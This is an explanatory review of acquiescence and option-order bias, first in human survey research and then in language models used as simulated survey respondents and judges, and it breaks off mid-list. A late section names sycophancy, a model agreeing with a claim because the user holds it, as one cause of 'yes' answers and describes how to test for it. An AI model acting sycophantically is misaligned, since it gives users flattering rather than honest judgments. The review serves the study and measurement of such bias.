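# Acquiescence and option-order bias in language models used as moral and preference judges

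## What survey research found about people who agree or pick the first option

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or question regardless of its content. Option-order bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. Survey researchers have studied both in people since the first half of the twentieth century. These biases matter again because people now ask language models many questions they once asked only each other, such as which of two replies is better, whether an act is wrong, or what a voter of a certain age and region thinks about taxes.

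Some respondents show acquiescence by ticking "agree" for both "I enjoy socializing" and, a page later in the same questionnaire, "I don't enjoy socializing". Option order can also affect answers. Suppose a telephone poll asks whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country, and half the sample hears "crime" first while the other half hears it last. Crime gets a few more votes from the people who heard it last.

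An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or approve outputs. Usually it receives a request and two candidate answers, and picks the better one. Sometimes it receives a single answer or a described action and returns a yes or no. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive.

A reward model is trained on preference data, which records which of two answers a person or a model preferred. It outputs a score or a comparison, which developers use to train another model to write answers that score well. A systematic error in the preference data can therefore affect the scores and, through them, the trained model.

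A simulated respondent is a language model answering a survey as if it were a person. Researchers often describe that person first, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. They collect many such answers and use them to replace a poll or to try one out before running it.

Models shift their answers with the order and wording of a question. It is harder to tell whether the causes are at all similar to those in people, and that first requires explaining why people do it.

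### Satisficing

The most influential account is the theory of satisficing, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick developed from the late 1980s on. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes four steps a respondent has to take to answer well. Given the statement "Local schools spend too much on sport", the respondent has to interpret it (too much compared with what?), search memory for anything relevant, combine the results into one judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the options offered. Krosnick calls doing all of this thoroughly "optimizing".

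Answering one question carefully is a lot of work, and questionnaires contain dozens. Many respondents therefore settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick calls satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, the respondent still goes through all four steps but searches memory less thoroughly and judges more hastily. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment, reads the question superficially, and looks in its wording for a cue to an easily defended answer. If the wording offers no cue, the respondent picks arbitrarily.

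People who test a claim tend to look for reasons in its favour before reasons against it. A respondent who tires halfway has therefore found reasons to agree and none to disagree, and so agrees. Given a list of options, the same respondent considers the first one and finds something in its favour, since survey options are usually plausible, then either stops there or only glances at the others.

Krosnick names three factors that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. A task is harder when the wording is obscure, the information is hard to recall, the interviewer goes fast or there are distractions. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic and an already formed judgment on it. Motivation is higher when respondents like to think, care about the topic, believe the survey is useful and are not yet tired.

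This theory predicts that respondents should agree or pick the first option more often as questions get harder for them, which can be tested on both people and models. Difficulty depends on the respondent, since a question about tariff law may be easy for a trade lawyer and hopeless for almost everyone else. Difficulty and ability are the parts of the theory that might apply to language models, because boredom and fatigue have no obvious counterpart in them.

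An early test by Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, gave a mixed result that later work has repeated. They used the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked Americans to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost ten percent of respondents gave all 13 the same rating. More educated people varied their ratings more, as the theory predicts (the correlation between education and the spread of a person's ratings was 0.25). But parents varied their ratings no more than people without children did, although the topic presumably mattered more to parents.

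### Telling a default from an opinion

A single answer doesn't show whether a person holds an opinion or chose the answer by default. If 60% of a sample agrees that schools spend too much on sport, some of them believe it and others would have agreed with any statement. Researchers separate the two with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide the sample in half, give each half a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Random assignment means the two halves hold the same opinions on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change in the question.

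The second version lists the options in reverse order to test for option-order bias. To test for acquiescence, it uses a reversed item, which is reworded so that agreeing expresses the opposite view. In one survey, some respondents answered "true" or "false" to the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others to the statement that he did not. Anyone with a firm belief about this would answer "true" to one statement and "false" to the other.

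Two versions that differ only in a feature that should not matter make a flip pair, and two numbers from it are enough to separate stance from bias. Call one of the possible answers X. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the respondent chooses X when the feature favours it (X comes first in the list, or agreeing means X), and $p_-$ the probability when the feature favours the alternative. Then

$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad \text{bias} = p_+ - p_-$$

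The stance formula gives X's average lead over the alternative. Across the two versions, X's average share is $(p_+ + p_-)/2$ and the alternative gets the rest, so the difference is $p_+ + p_- - 1$. It runs from 1 (always X) through 0 (no preference) to −1 (never X).

Suppose respondents choose X with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The stance is 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, and the bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Averaged over both orders, X beats the alternative by 65% to 35%, and moving X from second place to first raises its share by 30 percentage points. A researcher who used only the version with X first would have reported that X won by 80% to 20%, while one who used only the other version would have reported a tie.

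X could get 0.80 of the choices when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second for at least two reasons. Every respondent might lean towards X and shift a little with the order. Or 30 people in 100 might always take the first option, while the other 70 ignore the order and split 50 to 20 for X. In the second case, X leads by 43 points among the people who have a view, but by only 30 points in the average across both orders, because the 30 who always take the first option add equally to both sides. Balancing the order stops these people from favouring either option in the average, but they still shrink the lead.

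Bias is also different from noise. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has $p_+ = p_- = 0.50$, so their stance and bias are both zero, but they still pick different winners in the two versions half the time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the winner. A high flip rate alone is not evidence of bias towards the first option or any other position.

Estimates of acquiescence from reversed items should have somewhat wider error bars than estimates of order bias from reversed lists. Swapping two options keeps the question's wording the same, but reversing a statement produces a new sentence, often with a "not" that people can miss. Someone who is lukewarm about parties could also honestly disagree with both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing".

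### How much people agree regardless

Krosnick puts the average acquiescence effect at about 10%, based on several methods that give similar figures. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, which is a flip pair with a bias of 0.10. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. The 12-point difference is algebraically the same measure of bias, but it comes from asking the same people both versions instead of asking each half of a sample one version. In eight other studies, agreement with an assertion was 14 points higher than support for the same view when the question also presented the opposing view.

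Experimenters asked people to guess which answer, "agree" or "disagree", the experimenter was imagining. People guessed "agree" much more often, even though there was no question.

Ten percent is an average over samples of very different quality, though. The political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts had used true/false pairs like the one about the Pope to show that acquiescence inflates estimates of belief in conspiracies. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examined their data and found 14 respondents whose education the survey platform had coded as −3105, for "none of the above". The original analysis had treated that code as an actual amount of schooling. Without those 14, acquiescence was largest among the most educated, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The paper repeated the survey in August 2025, on the same cheap online panel and on a better one. The bias was about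 12 points on the cheap panel and about 5 on the better one, where it had no relation to education. The paper concludes that careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom claimed degrees they did not have, had produced the reversed pattern.

That only partly reconciles satisficing theory with the conflicting result. If low ability drives acquiescence, the less educated people on the better panel should have acquiesced more, but they did not.

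Acquiescence can distort correlations as well as headline percentages. If two questionnaires both word their items so that agreement earns a high score, a person who agrees with everything scores high on both, and the two traits look related. The 160 tests in *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) show that this can badly distort the estimated relationship between two constructs, and can reverse its sign. The usual remedy is a balanced scale, with as many reversed items as ordinary ones, but the estimates still varied with the choice of scale and statistical model.

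Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, arguing that some people are agreeable and polite in all their dealings, including when they answer questionnaires. Sociologists have pointed to deference, with respondents endorsing what seems to be the view of a higher-status interviewer. Satisficing theory attributes acquiescence to the one-sided search for reasons described above. A related idea, which *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* traces to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that understanding a statement involves briefly accepting it. Rejecting it takes a further step, which respondents with little ability or motivation may never take.

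The evidence Krosnick collected gives little support to the idea that people acquiesce out of deference. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many did not. The evidence for personality is slightly stronger. People who acquiesce are somewhat more sociable and cooperative, and the tendency is fairly stable over months (a correlation of 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four). Over four years the correlation drops to about 0.35. Between different sets of agree/disagree questions in one sitting, it averages only 0.34 and is higher when the questions are closer together, which suggests that much of what looks like personality is a temporary state.

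Of the explanations for acquiescence, satisficing is supported by the most findings. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult, when researchers have encouraged guessing, when respondents are tired, and when interviews are done by telephone rather than face to face. It is also more common among people with weaker cognitive skills. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* reports the same link in more recent personality questionnaires. Personal importance is again the exception, since people who care less about a topic, or hold their views on it less firmly, do not acquiesce more.

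These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Low effort explains when people fall back on a default answer, but not why that default is "agree" rather than "disagree". To explain that, the low-effort theory also needs politeness or people's tendency to look for reasons a statement is true. A respondent could therefore rely more on a default as questions get harder, but have a default other than "agree".

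### First in print, last in speech

Studies of option order once seemed to conflict. Some found an advantage for the first option (primacy), some found one for the last (recency), and others found no effect. Krosnick sorted the studies by whether people read or heard the options. Every order effect on record was primacy when people read the options, and nearly every one was recency when they heard them.

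The explanation is mostly about timing. A reader can dwell on the top option and tire before the bottom one. A listener cannot: the interviewer reads out the second option before the listener has thought about the first, and the only option left standing when the interviewer pauses is the last. It is also the one the listener remembers best. (These findings concern options with no natural order, such as unemployment and crime. On rating scales, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", primacy turned up in speech as well.)

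A language model doesn't fit either case neatly. It receives text, as a reader does, but most current models process each word using only the words before it, so the earlier option can affect how the later one is processed, but not the reverse. The theory therefore predicts that order effects in models will be larger on harder questions, but not which option they will favor.

In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, with an average of 853 people in each. They measured the share of people choosing an option when it came last minus the share choosing it when it came first, which is the bias of a flip pair. The mean was 2.19 percentage points in favour of the last option. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant recency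 effect and under 2% a significant primacy effect, while the rest showed no detectable effect of order.

The average order effect is small, but it varies across questions and respondents. Holbrook and colleagues built an index of how hard each question was to understand, based on the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. In their regression, the order effect was about 18 points larger at the top of the index than at the bottom. Effects were also larger when the options were whole sentences, when many questions had come before, and, for the hardest questions, among people with the least education. Satisficing theory predicts all of these patterns.

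They also found an effect that has less to do with effort. Questions that begin "Which of the following..." lead people to wait until they have heard all the options, and these produced more recency than questions that let people start thinking early, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Two equally difficult questions can therefore show different order effects because the interviewer pauses in different places.

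In *Asking about Complex Policies*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2025) asked 6,291 respondents over three years for their opinions on 40 complex issues before the US Supreme Court, and randomized the order of the options. Overall, people were 2.8 percentage points more likely to pick an option when it was listed first, an effect similar in size to the telephone effect but opposite in direction. For people who knew little and were answering long questions, the predicted effect was 17.4 points. Because that figure comes from a statistical model of the most sensitive group, it is better evidence that question length and lack of knowledge compound each other than of the exact size of the effect.

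In this study, neither the complexity of the question nor the respondent's education made a difference to the order effect. Jessee and colleagues advise survey writers to be brief, even if extra words would make the language simpler. If they are right, "harder" in the prediction should be read more narrowly, as meaning more text to hold in mind and less knowledge of the subject, rather than a more complex question or less schooling. Krosnick's definition of ability already included knowledge of the subject, for which education was a convenient proxy but, on this evidence, a poor one.

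Krosnick suggested that the effects of question difficulty and low ability should multiply, so that hard questions would worsen the answers of less able respondents most. According to *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, only one in five of the studies that tested for this effect found it.

Some order effects have little to do with satisficing. Keusch and Yan (2018), in *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, had 502 members of an Austrian online panel rate logos and advertisements on six-point scales. Half saw the scale run from "totally applies" to "does not apply at all", and the other half saw it reversed. When the low end came first, 68% chose from the low half of the scale to rate whether the first brand's logo looked trustworthy, compared with 32.5% when the low end came last. All 55 ratings shifted in the same direction, many by more than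 20 percentage points.

These effects are very large by the standards of this literature. People who rushed through the questionnaire (about 8% of the sample) shifted more than the rest, which supports satisficing. But careful respondents also shifted, and neither age nor education made a difference. Keusch and Yan favor anchoring as the explanation, in which people take the start of the scale as a reference point, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Anchoring could also be called a shortcut, but people take it on easy questions, with no sign that they are struggling, so the prediction about difficulty does not account for it.

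Order can also indicate, or seem to indicate, which part of a question matters most. Krosnick describes experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever the question mentioned later, because in ordinary conversation the background comes first and the main point afterwards. Respondents who reason this way show an order effect even though they are paying close attention.

Experience with a questionnaire does not seem to reduce these tendencies. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, followed members of a German online panel through six waves and measured how often they took the first option, agreed, or said "don't know". They found satisficing in every wave, large enough to move individual estimates by 15 percent or more. It did not change over time, even among people who had answered the same questions in all six waves. Repetition should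 have made those questions easier but may also have made them duller, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Opinions on things that do not exist

A question about something invented is the extreme case of a difficult question, because respondents have nothing to remember and their answers must come from somewhere else. The best-known example is the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the political scientist George Bishop made up for a survey. When he asked people whether Congress should repeal it, a third gave a firm opinion one way or the other, according to a University of Cincinnati (2019) news item headed *Vanity Fair*. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

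The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in the 1960s that people without a view on an issue answer at random. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser disagreed. They argued that people work out a plausible meaning from the issue's name and then give an honest opinion of that. When they asked about a fictitious Agricultural Trade Act, about two thirds of those who gave an opinion supported it, whereas random answers would have split about evenly. They also heard respondents muttering guesses about what the act might be.

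Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* that an uneven split does not settle the matter, because acquiescence would also produce majority support for an imaginary law. In August 2019, they asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations, six of them fictitious, was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could avoid answering only by clicking "continue", but nobody had told them they could.

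| Invented organisation | No "don't know" option: positive / negative | With "don't know" option: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69% / 17% | 48% / 15% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65% / 13% | 32% / 9% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43% / 22% | 14% / 8% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33% / 33% | 12% / 12% |
| World Space Agency | 39% / 20% | 14% / 7% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 23% / 17% | 3% / 4% |

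The names affected people's answers. An Environmental Court, which sounds like a good thing, got four positive answers for each negative one. A Nuclear Forum divided people evenly, and a foundation named after no one recognizable drew the fewest opinions. Neither purely random answers nor a habit of approving everything could produce this pattern.

But the respondents answered quickly, in about three seconds on average, and the quicker the answer, the more likely it was to be a pseudo-opinion. The effect is small, around one percentage point for each second by which a person departed from their usual pace, and there are signs that it reverses among the very slowest respondents. Andersen and colleagues interpret this as weak satisficing, in which people glance at the name, have a reaction, and report it. This matters for studying defaults because a question stripped of all real information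 still has cues in its wording, and a hasty inference from those cues can be mistaken for a bias.

In a British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a policy that did not exist. Earlier American research had found this habit mostly among less educated people. Perhaps people who have just claimed an interest in politics feel they ought to have a view. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger when the question about interest came first.

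Offering "don't know" works well against pseudo-opinions, cutting them by about 35 percentage points on average in the German experiment. Its effect on questions about real things is much less clear. Krosnick expected the remaining answers to be more reliable when people without opinions could opt out, but there was no such gain in study after study. When interviewers pressed people who had said "don't know" to answer anyway, their answers were often valid, in that they predicted other things about the person. Krosnick's explanation is that "don't know" is an easy way out, taken both by people who have no view and by people who have one but would rather not make the effort to recall it.

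Leaving out the option to decline also causes problems. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* argues that on unfamiliar issues it produces more random answers, moving measured support towards 50–50. Forcing answers can also make unrelated opinions appear correlated. Krosnick and Alwin describe a case from Schuman and Presser's work, in which Americans were asked whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly correlated when respondents had no way to decline. When the researchers offered that option and excluded those who took it, the correlation fell to zero.

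The 2025 experiments with true and false statements tested whether a "don't know" option also reduces acquiescence, by offering "Not sure" to a random part of the sample. People who agree for lack of a better answer could then choose that instead. On the better of the two panels, the bias towards "true" was strongest among the people who had the option.

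## Language models answering population surveys

Researchers can run a split-ballot experiment on a language model by asking it the same question with the answer options in every possible order, starting a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) did this with 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey on topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. It tested 43 models, from early ones with 110 million parameters to GPT-4, and compared their answers with those of about 3.2 million people in 2019.

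A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The researchers listed the options under A, B and so on, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and looked up the probability of each label as the next token instead of having the models write out an answer. If "A" had a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, they rescaled these to 0.75 and 0.25 and treated the result as the model's distribution of answers.

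The content of the question made little difference to how lopsided the models' answers were. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, yet each model's answers were about as lopsided on one question as on the other. Larger models gave more even answers than smaller ones, whatever the question.

A pull towards "A" explains most of this. To measure it, the researchers shuffled the answers through all possible orders (a sample of them for the longest lists and for OpenAI's models) while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, and then computed

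$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that ignores labels and places scores 0, and one that always answers "A" scores 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in models with extra training to follow instructions as in those without it. Because "A" was always on the first line, this test can't separate label bias from primacy. But the pull persisted when the researchers also moved the line labelled "A" around the list, so at least some of it is label bias.

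When answers were averaged over all option orders, base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave every option nearly the same share on every question. A pure label bias produces this result. If a model always picks "A", and each of the $k$ answers is labelled "A" equally often, each answer gets a share of $1/k$. In the terms of a flip pair, the bias is 1 and the stance is 0. Instruction-tuned models were further from an even split, but mostly not in the direction of the census. GPT-4 resembled people most, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

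The questionnaire may explain some of this. The researchers didn't describe a person for the model to play, and a model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split is defensible for some of these questions. An even split is harder to defend on opinion questions, where researchers were already using the same method to work out whose views a model represents.

### Why even answers look representative

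Suppose a survey asks three groups two yes-or-no questions, and a respondent with no views tosses a coin for each.

| Group | "Yes" to more money for trains | "Yes" to a lower voting age | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 55% | 48% | 3.5 points |
| Commuters | 15% | 75% | 30 points |
| Pensioners | 90% | 20% | 35 points |

The coin scores as highly representative of students because the questions divide students evenly. It would score the same way for pensioners if they were the evenly divided group.

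The same thing happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. For a model that gives option $i$ a share $R_i$ and a group that gives it $C_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i R_i \log(R_i/C_i)$. If there are $k$ options and every $R_i$ equals $1/k$, this becomes $-\log k - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \log C_i$, which depends only on the group's answers and is smallest when they are evenly spread across the options.

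In both census data and opinion surveys with thousands of questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models most resembled the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the well-represented groups had the most even answers within their demographic categories, and the poorly represented groups had the least even. Three of the larger instruction-tuned models did not fit the pattern at first, but at least one of them, Llama 2 70B Chat, did after its answers were averaged over option orders. So a ranking of groups by similarity to a model is weak evidence about the model's opinions unless the model's answers differ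 clearly from an even split.

### Order effects that differ from people's

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, from Meta's Llama 2 series and from OpenAI, for five response biases that survey researchers have found in people. These included acquiescence, option-order bias, and the effects of dropping a "don't know" option or changing the number of points on a scale. They also made three changes that don't affect people's answers, such as adding typos. The models did not generally behave like people. Some changes moved their answers significantly in the opposite direction to the human bias, and some of the changes that don't affect people also moved the models' answers significantly.

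Models' sensitivity to typos counts against explaining their survey biases as human-like satisficing. When people satisfice, option order matters because their effort runs out partway through the list, and a misspelt word doesn't change that. If swapping two letters also changes a model's answer, the answer depends on the exact text in ways that satisficing doesn't describe, and a shift after reversing the options may be another example. Typos could increase satisficing by making questions harder to read, but they should then push models towards the defaults that people fall back on, such as agreeing, rather than just changing their answers.

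Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger test on nine models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and seven models with at most eight billion parameters. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and asked each model every question 25 times in each of twelve versions, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. They recorded the option label each model wrote rather than its token probabilities.

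All nine models showed recency bias, choosing the option that originally stood first more often when reversing the list put it last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with a median of 82%. The largest increase started from a small count, because each model gave 1,550 answers in each order and a count above 73 could not have risen 21-fold.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of position, though, because the reversal also moved "don't know" from the bottom of the list to the top. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each option kept its number, so a bias towards particular numbers could account for some of the shift.

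The title describes these biases as human-like, but I would apply that description only to the finding that option order affects answers at all. The World Values Survey questions are mostly written rating scales, on which people favour the earlier options, so the models' recency bias, a preference for later options, is the opposite of the human one.

A second experiment on the same survey also found recency. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to simulate ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. They reversed the response scale for a random half of the samples, then converted all answers back to the original direction and put them on a range from 0 to 1. The average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, or 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale, and every group shifted towards options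 late in the list. Reversing the scale also caused a large shift in the answers of the Austrian respondents who rated logos and advertisements, but towards options early in the list.

The simulated liberal averaged 0.48 in one order and 0.26 in the other, and the simulated conservative averaged 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the scale therefore moved the average several times further than changing the respondent's politics did. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of politics, because liberals score higher than conservatives on some questions and lower on others, so these differences cancel in the average, while the order effect adds up.

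### Agreement among simulated employees

The most recent evidence on acquiescence is an October 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, *Probable but Not Valid*. They had 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 statements about their work, their engagement and their attitude to change. They gave each model eleven facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education, position and tenure, and asked it to answer as that person would. Forty-seven of the models generated text. Another fourteen were decision models, which several companies began to offer in autumn 2026 and which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of generating text.

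Thirteen of the statements were reversed items. Let $F$ be the average agreement with ordinary statements on the two questionnaires that contained reversed items, and $R$ the average agreement with the reversed ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The acquiescence index is

$$\frac{F + R}{2} - 0.5$$

If the two sets of statements were exact opposites, the index would be half the bias of a flip pair, and $F - R$ would be the stance. If people also agreed only out of conviction, $F$ and $R$ would add up to 1 and the index would be 0. The real statements aren't exact opposites, so the audit reports how far each model's index is from the human index, in standard deviations among people. Zero in the table below means that the model agrees as much as these employees, who may have been acquiescing themselves.

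| Respondent | Ordinary statements | Reversed statements | Acquiescence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 47 text-generating models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 |
| gpt-5.4-mini, text | +0.35 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna, text | −0.66 | +1.71 | +0.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision model | +0.78 | +2.18 | +1.48 |
| Jev 1.13, decision model | +1.10 | +0.92 | +1.01 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 |
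| Solar Decide Flash, decision model | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 |

The index alone would be misleading here. The typical text-generating model scores +0.21, close to the human score, but it agrees much less than people with ordinary statements and much more with reversed ones. These models' answers are closer to the middle of the scale. At the median, they chose the midpoint in 38% of answers, against 21% for people, and an endpoint in 3%, against 27%.

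Solar Decide Flash fits the definition of acquiescence, since it agrees far more than people do with both ordinary and reversed statements. Jev 1.13 and two other decision models do the same to a lesser degree. Microsoft-Decision-1 has a high index for a different reason. It treated most reversed statements as if they pointed the same way as the ordinary ones, rating "I usually resist new ideas" at 3.86 out of 5 on average, while people gave it 1.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call this misresponse, and it accounts for most or all of the excess agreement in seven of the fourteen decision models. People also misread reversed items, but a model that does so this consistently is taking the statements to mean their opposites rather than agreeing regardless of content.

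### Personas, newer models and other ways of reading the answer

Describing a respondent in the prompt doesn't seem to remove order effects. When Williams and colleagues used a sentence to describe the person, the shift was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the ten groups. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 with OpinionGPT, versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group. Williams and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the underlying model.

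Part of the problem may be that the descriptions contain so little information. In the Lithuanian data, a statistical model given the same eleven facts and trained on data from 163 other employees predicted a person's answers only 1.0% better than the general distribution of answers did. A language model given those facts therefore has to base most of each answer on something else.

Larger models generally answer more consistently. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, and the one-billion-parameter Llama on none. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model did so on 68%.

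There is less evidence on whether newer models are better. The order experiments above used models that are now about two years old or older, and the October 2026 audit didn't vary the order of the options. The audit compared successive releases in ten product lines, using an overall score for resemblance to the human data. The newest release scored below its predecessor from the earlier audit in eight lines, by more than sampling noise in five of them, and no line improved by more than noise. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 models. The newer models' answers also varied less. The overall score doesn't measure acquiescence. The table includes only one pair from the same product line, and the acquiescence index rose from gpt-5.4-mini to its successor, GPT-6 Luna, but one pair is very weak evidence. Newer models are far more capable at most other things, but I see no support here for assuming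 that the next release will fix the problem.

How the answer is read from the model matters a great deal. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of doing this on ten models and four political surveys, producing 32 million simulated responses. They asked each question with the options in original and reversed order, and with and without labels such as "A". They then measured how well each simulated person's answers agreed across these formats using Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

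| How the researchers obtained the answer | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model must write one of the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model writes its reasoning, then one of the options | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Model answers freely, then classifies its own answer | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The American Community Survey study took roughly the approach of reading the first token, which is the least stable of the four methods for large models. It therefore probably overstates how much labels and order affect a large model that writes its answer out. The method can't fully explain the bias, because the World Values Survey experiments used written answers and still found recency bias. For the smallest models, no method gave stable answers. Reasoning before answering didn't help either, which counts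 somewhat against the idea that models fall back on a default through lack of effort.

The decision models show the same thing under a single model name. GPT-6 Luna's index was +0.53 when it generated text and +1.48 when it returned probabilities. But the two runs also differed in prompt language and in how the model sampled its answers, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both services ran the same model.

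Researchers who only need a group average can present the options in both orders equally often, as Williams and colleagues did for their main results, or estimate the bias toward each label and subtract it. Either method removes the bias from the average, but neither produces an opinion where the model had none, as the even splits in the census study show.

### Matching a total without the human reasons

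Simulated respondents sometimes reproduce human averages closely. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey. When a Mistral model reasoned first and chose its words with some randomness, its average answers were about as close to American averages as one Western country's are to another's (a mean squared difference of 0.022, on scales from 0 to 1). When the same model always took the most probable next word instead, the difference was 0.188, more than the difference between the United States and Iran.

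Averages also don't show how opinions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent and computed the correlation between every pair of questions. On his measure of the distance between two sets of correlations, human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup with the excellent averages differed from Americans by 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. Llama 3 had worse averages but closer correlations, at 1.29, which was still outside the human range.

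Williams and colleagues found a similar mismatch across their ten groups. Training on Reddit posts brought the distribution of answers closer to the survey than describing a persona did. The persona did slightly better on the correlations between questions, though neither method reproduced them well. The simulated correlations correlated with the real ones at 0.09 for the trained versions and 0.16 for the personas, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

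A model can get even the difference between two groups right by accident. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026, *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*) used a European survey in which adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those over 65 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. They asked three models to answer as a person of a given country and age group. Mistral Small 4 reversed the age gap in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra reversed it in Italy and Poland. Both greatly overestimated loneliness in old age, which matches a common stereotype.

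DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the gap between young and old right everywhere. In France, its gap was 0.93 points on a scale from 3 to 9, close to the survey's 1.00. But it underestimated both groups by about the same amount, putting the young at 4.34 where the survey had 5.05, and the old at 3.40 where the survey had 4.06. These errors nearly cancelled when Li and colleagues took the difference.

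## Questions that invite the model to agree

A model that answers "yes" to "This clause is unfair, isn't it?" may have judged the clause unfair. It may also have acquiesced, meaning that it would have agreed with any other claim too. It may have an answer-word bias, a pull towards the word "yes" or "no" regardless of the judgment the word expresses. Or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with a view because the user holds it.

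One answer can't separate these, but changes to the question can:

| Change to the question | Acquiescence | Answer-word bias towards "yes" | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Do you disagree?", so that "yes" rejects the claim | Says "no" | Says "yes" | Follows the user's view |
| Replace "yes" and "no" with letters | Still agrees | Pull disappears | Still agrees with the user |
| Remove every sign of the user's view | Still agrees | Still says "yes" | Pull disappears |

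### Legal questions asked in five ways

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the largest study of acquiescence in classification, uses the first change. Braun put about 7,600 two-option questions to five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks needed legal knowledge, such as recognising hearsay, while others were mostly linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term.

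Each question had five phrasings. The neutral one offered both options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." The others asked for a yes or no:

- "Is this clause valid?"
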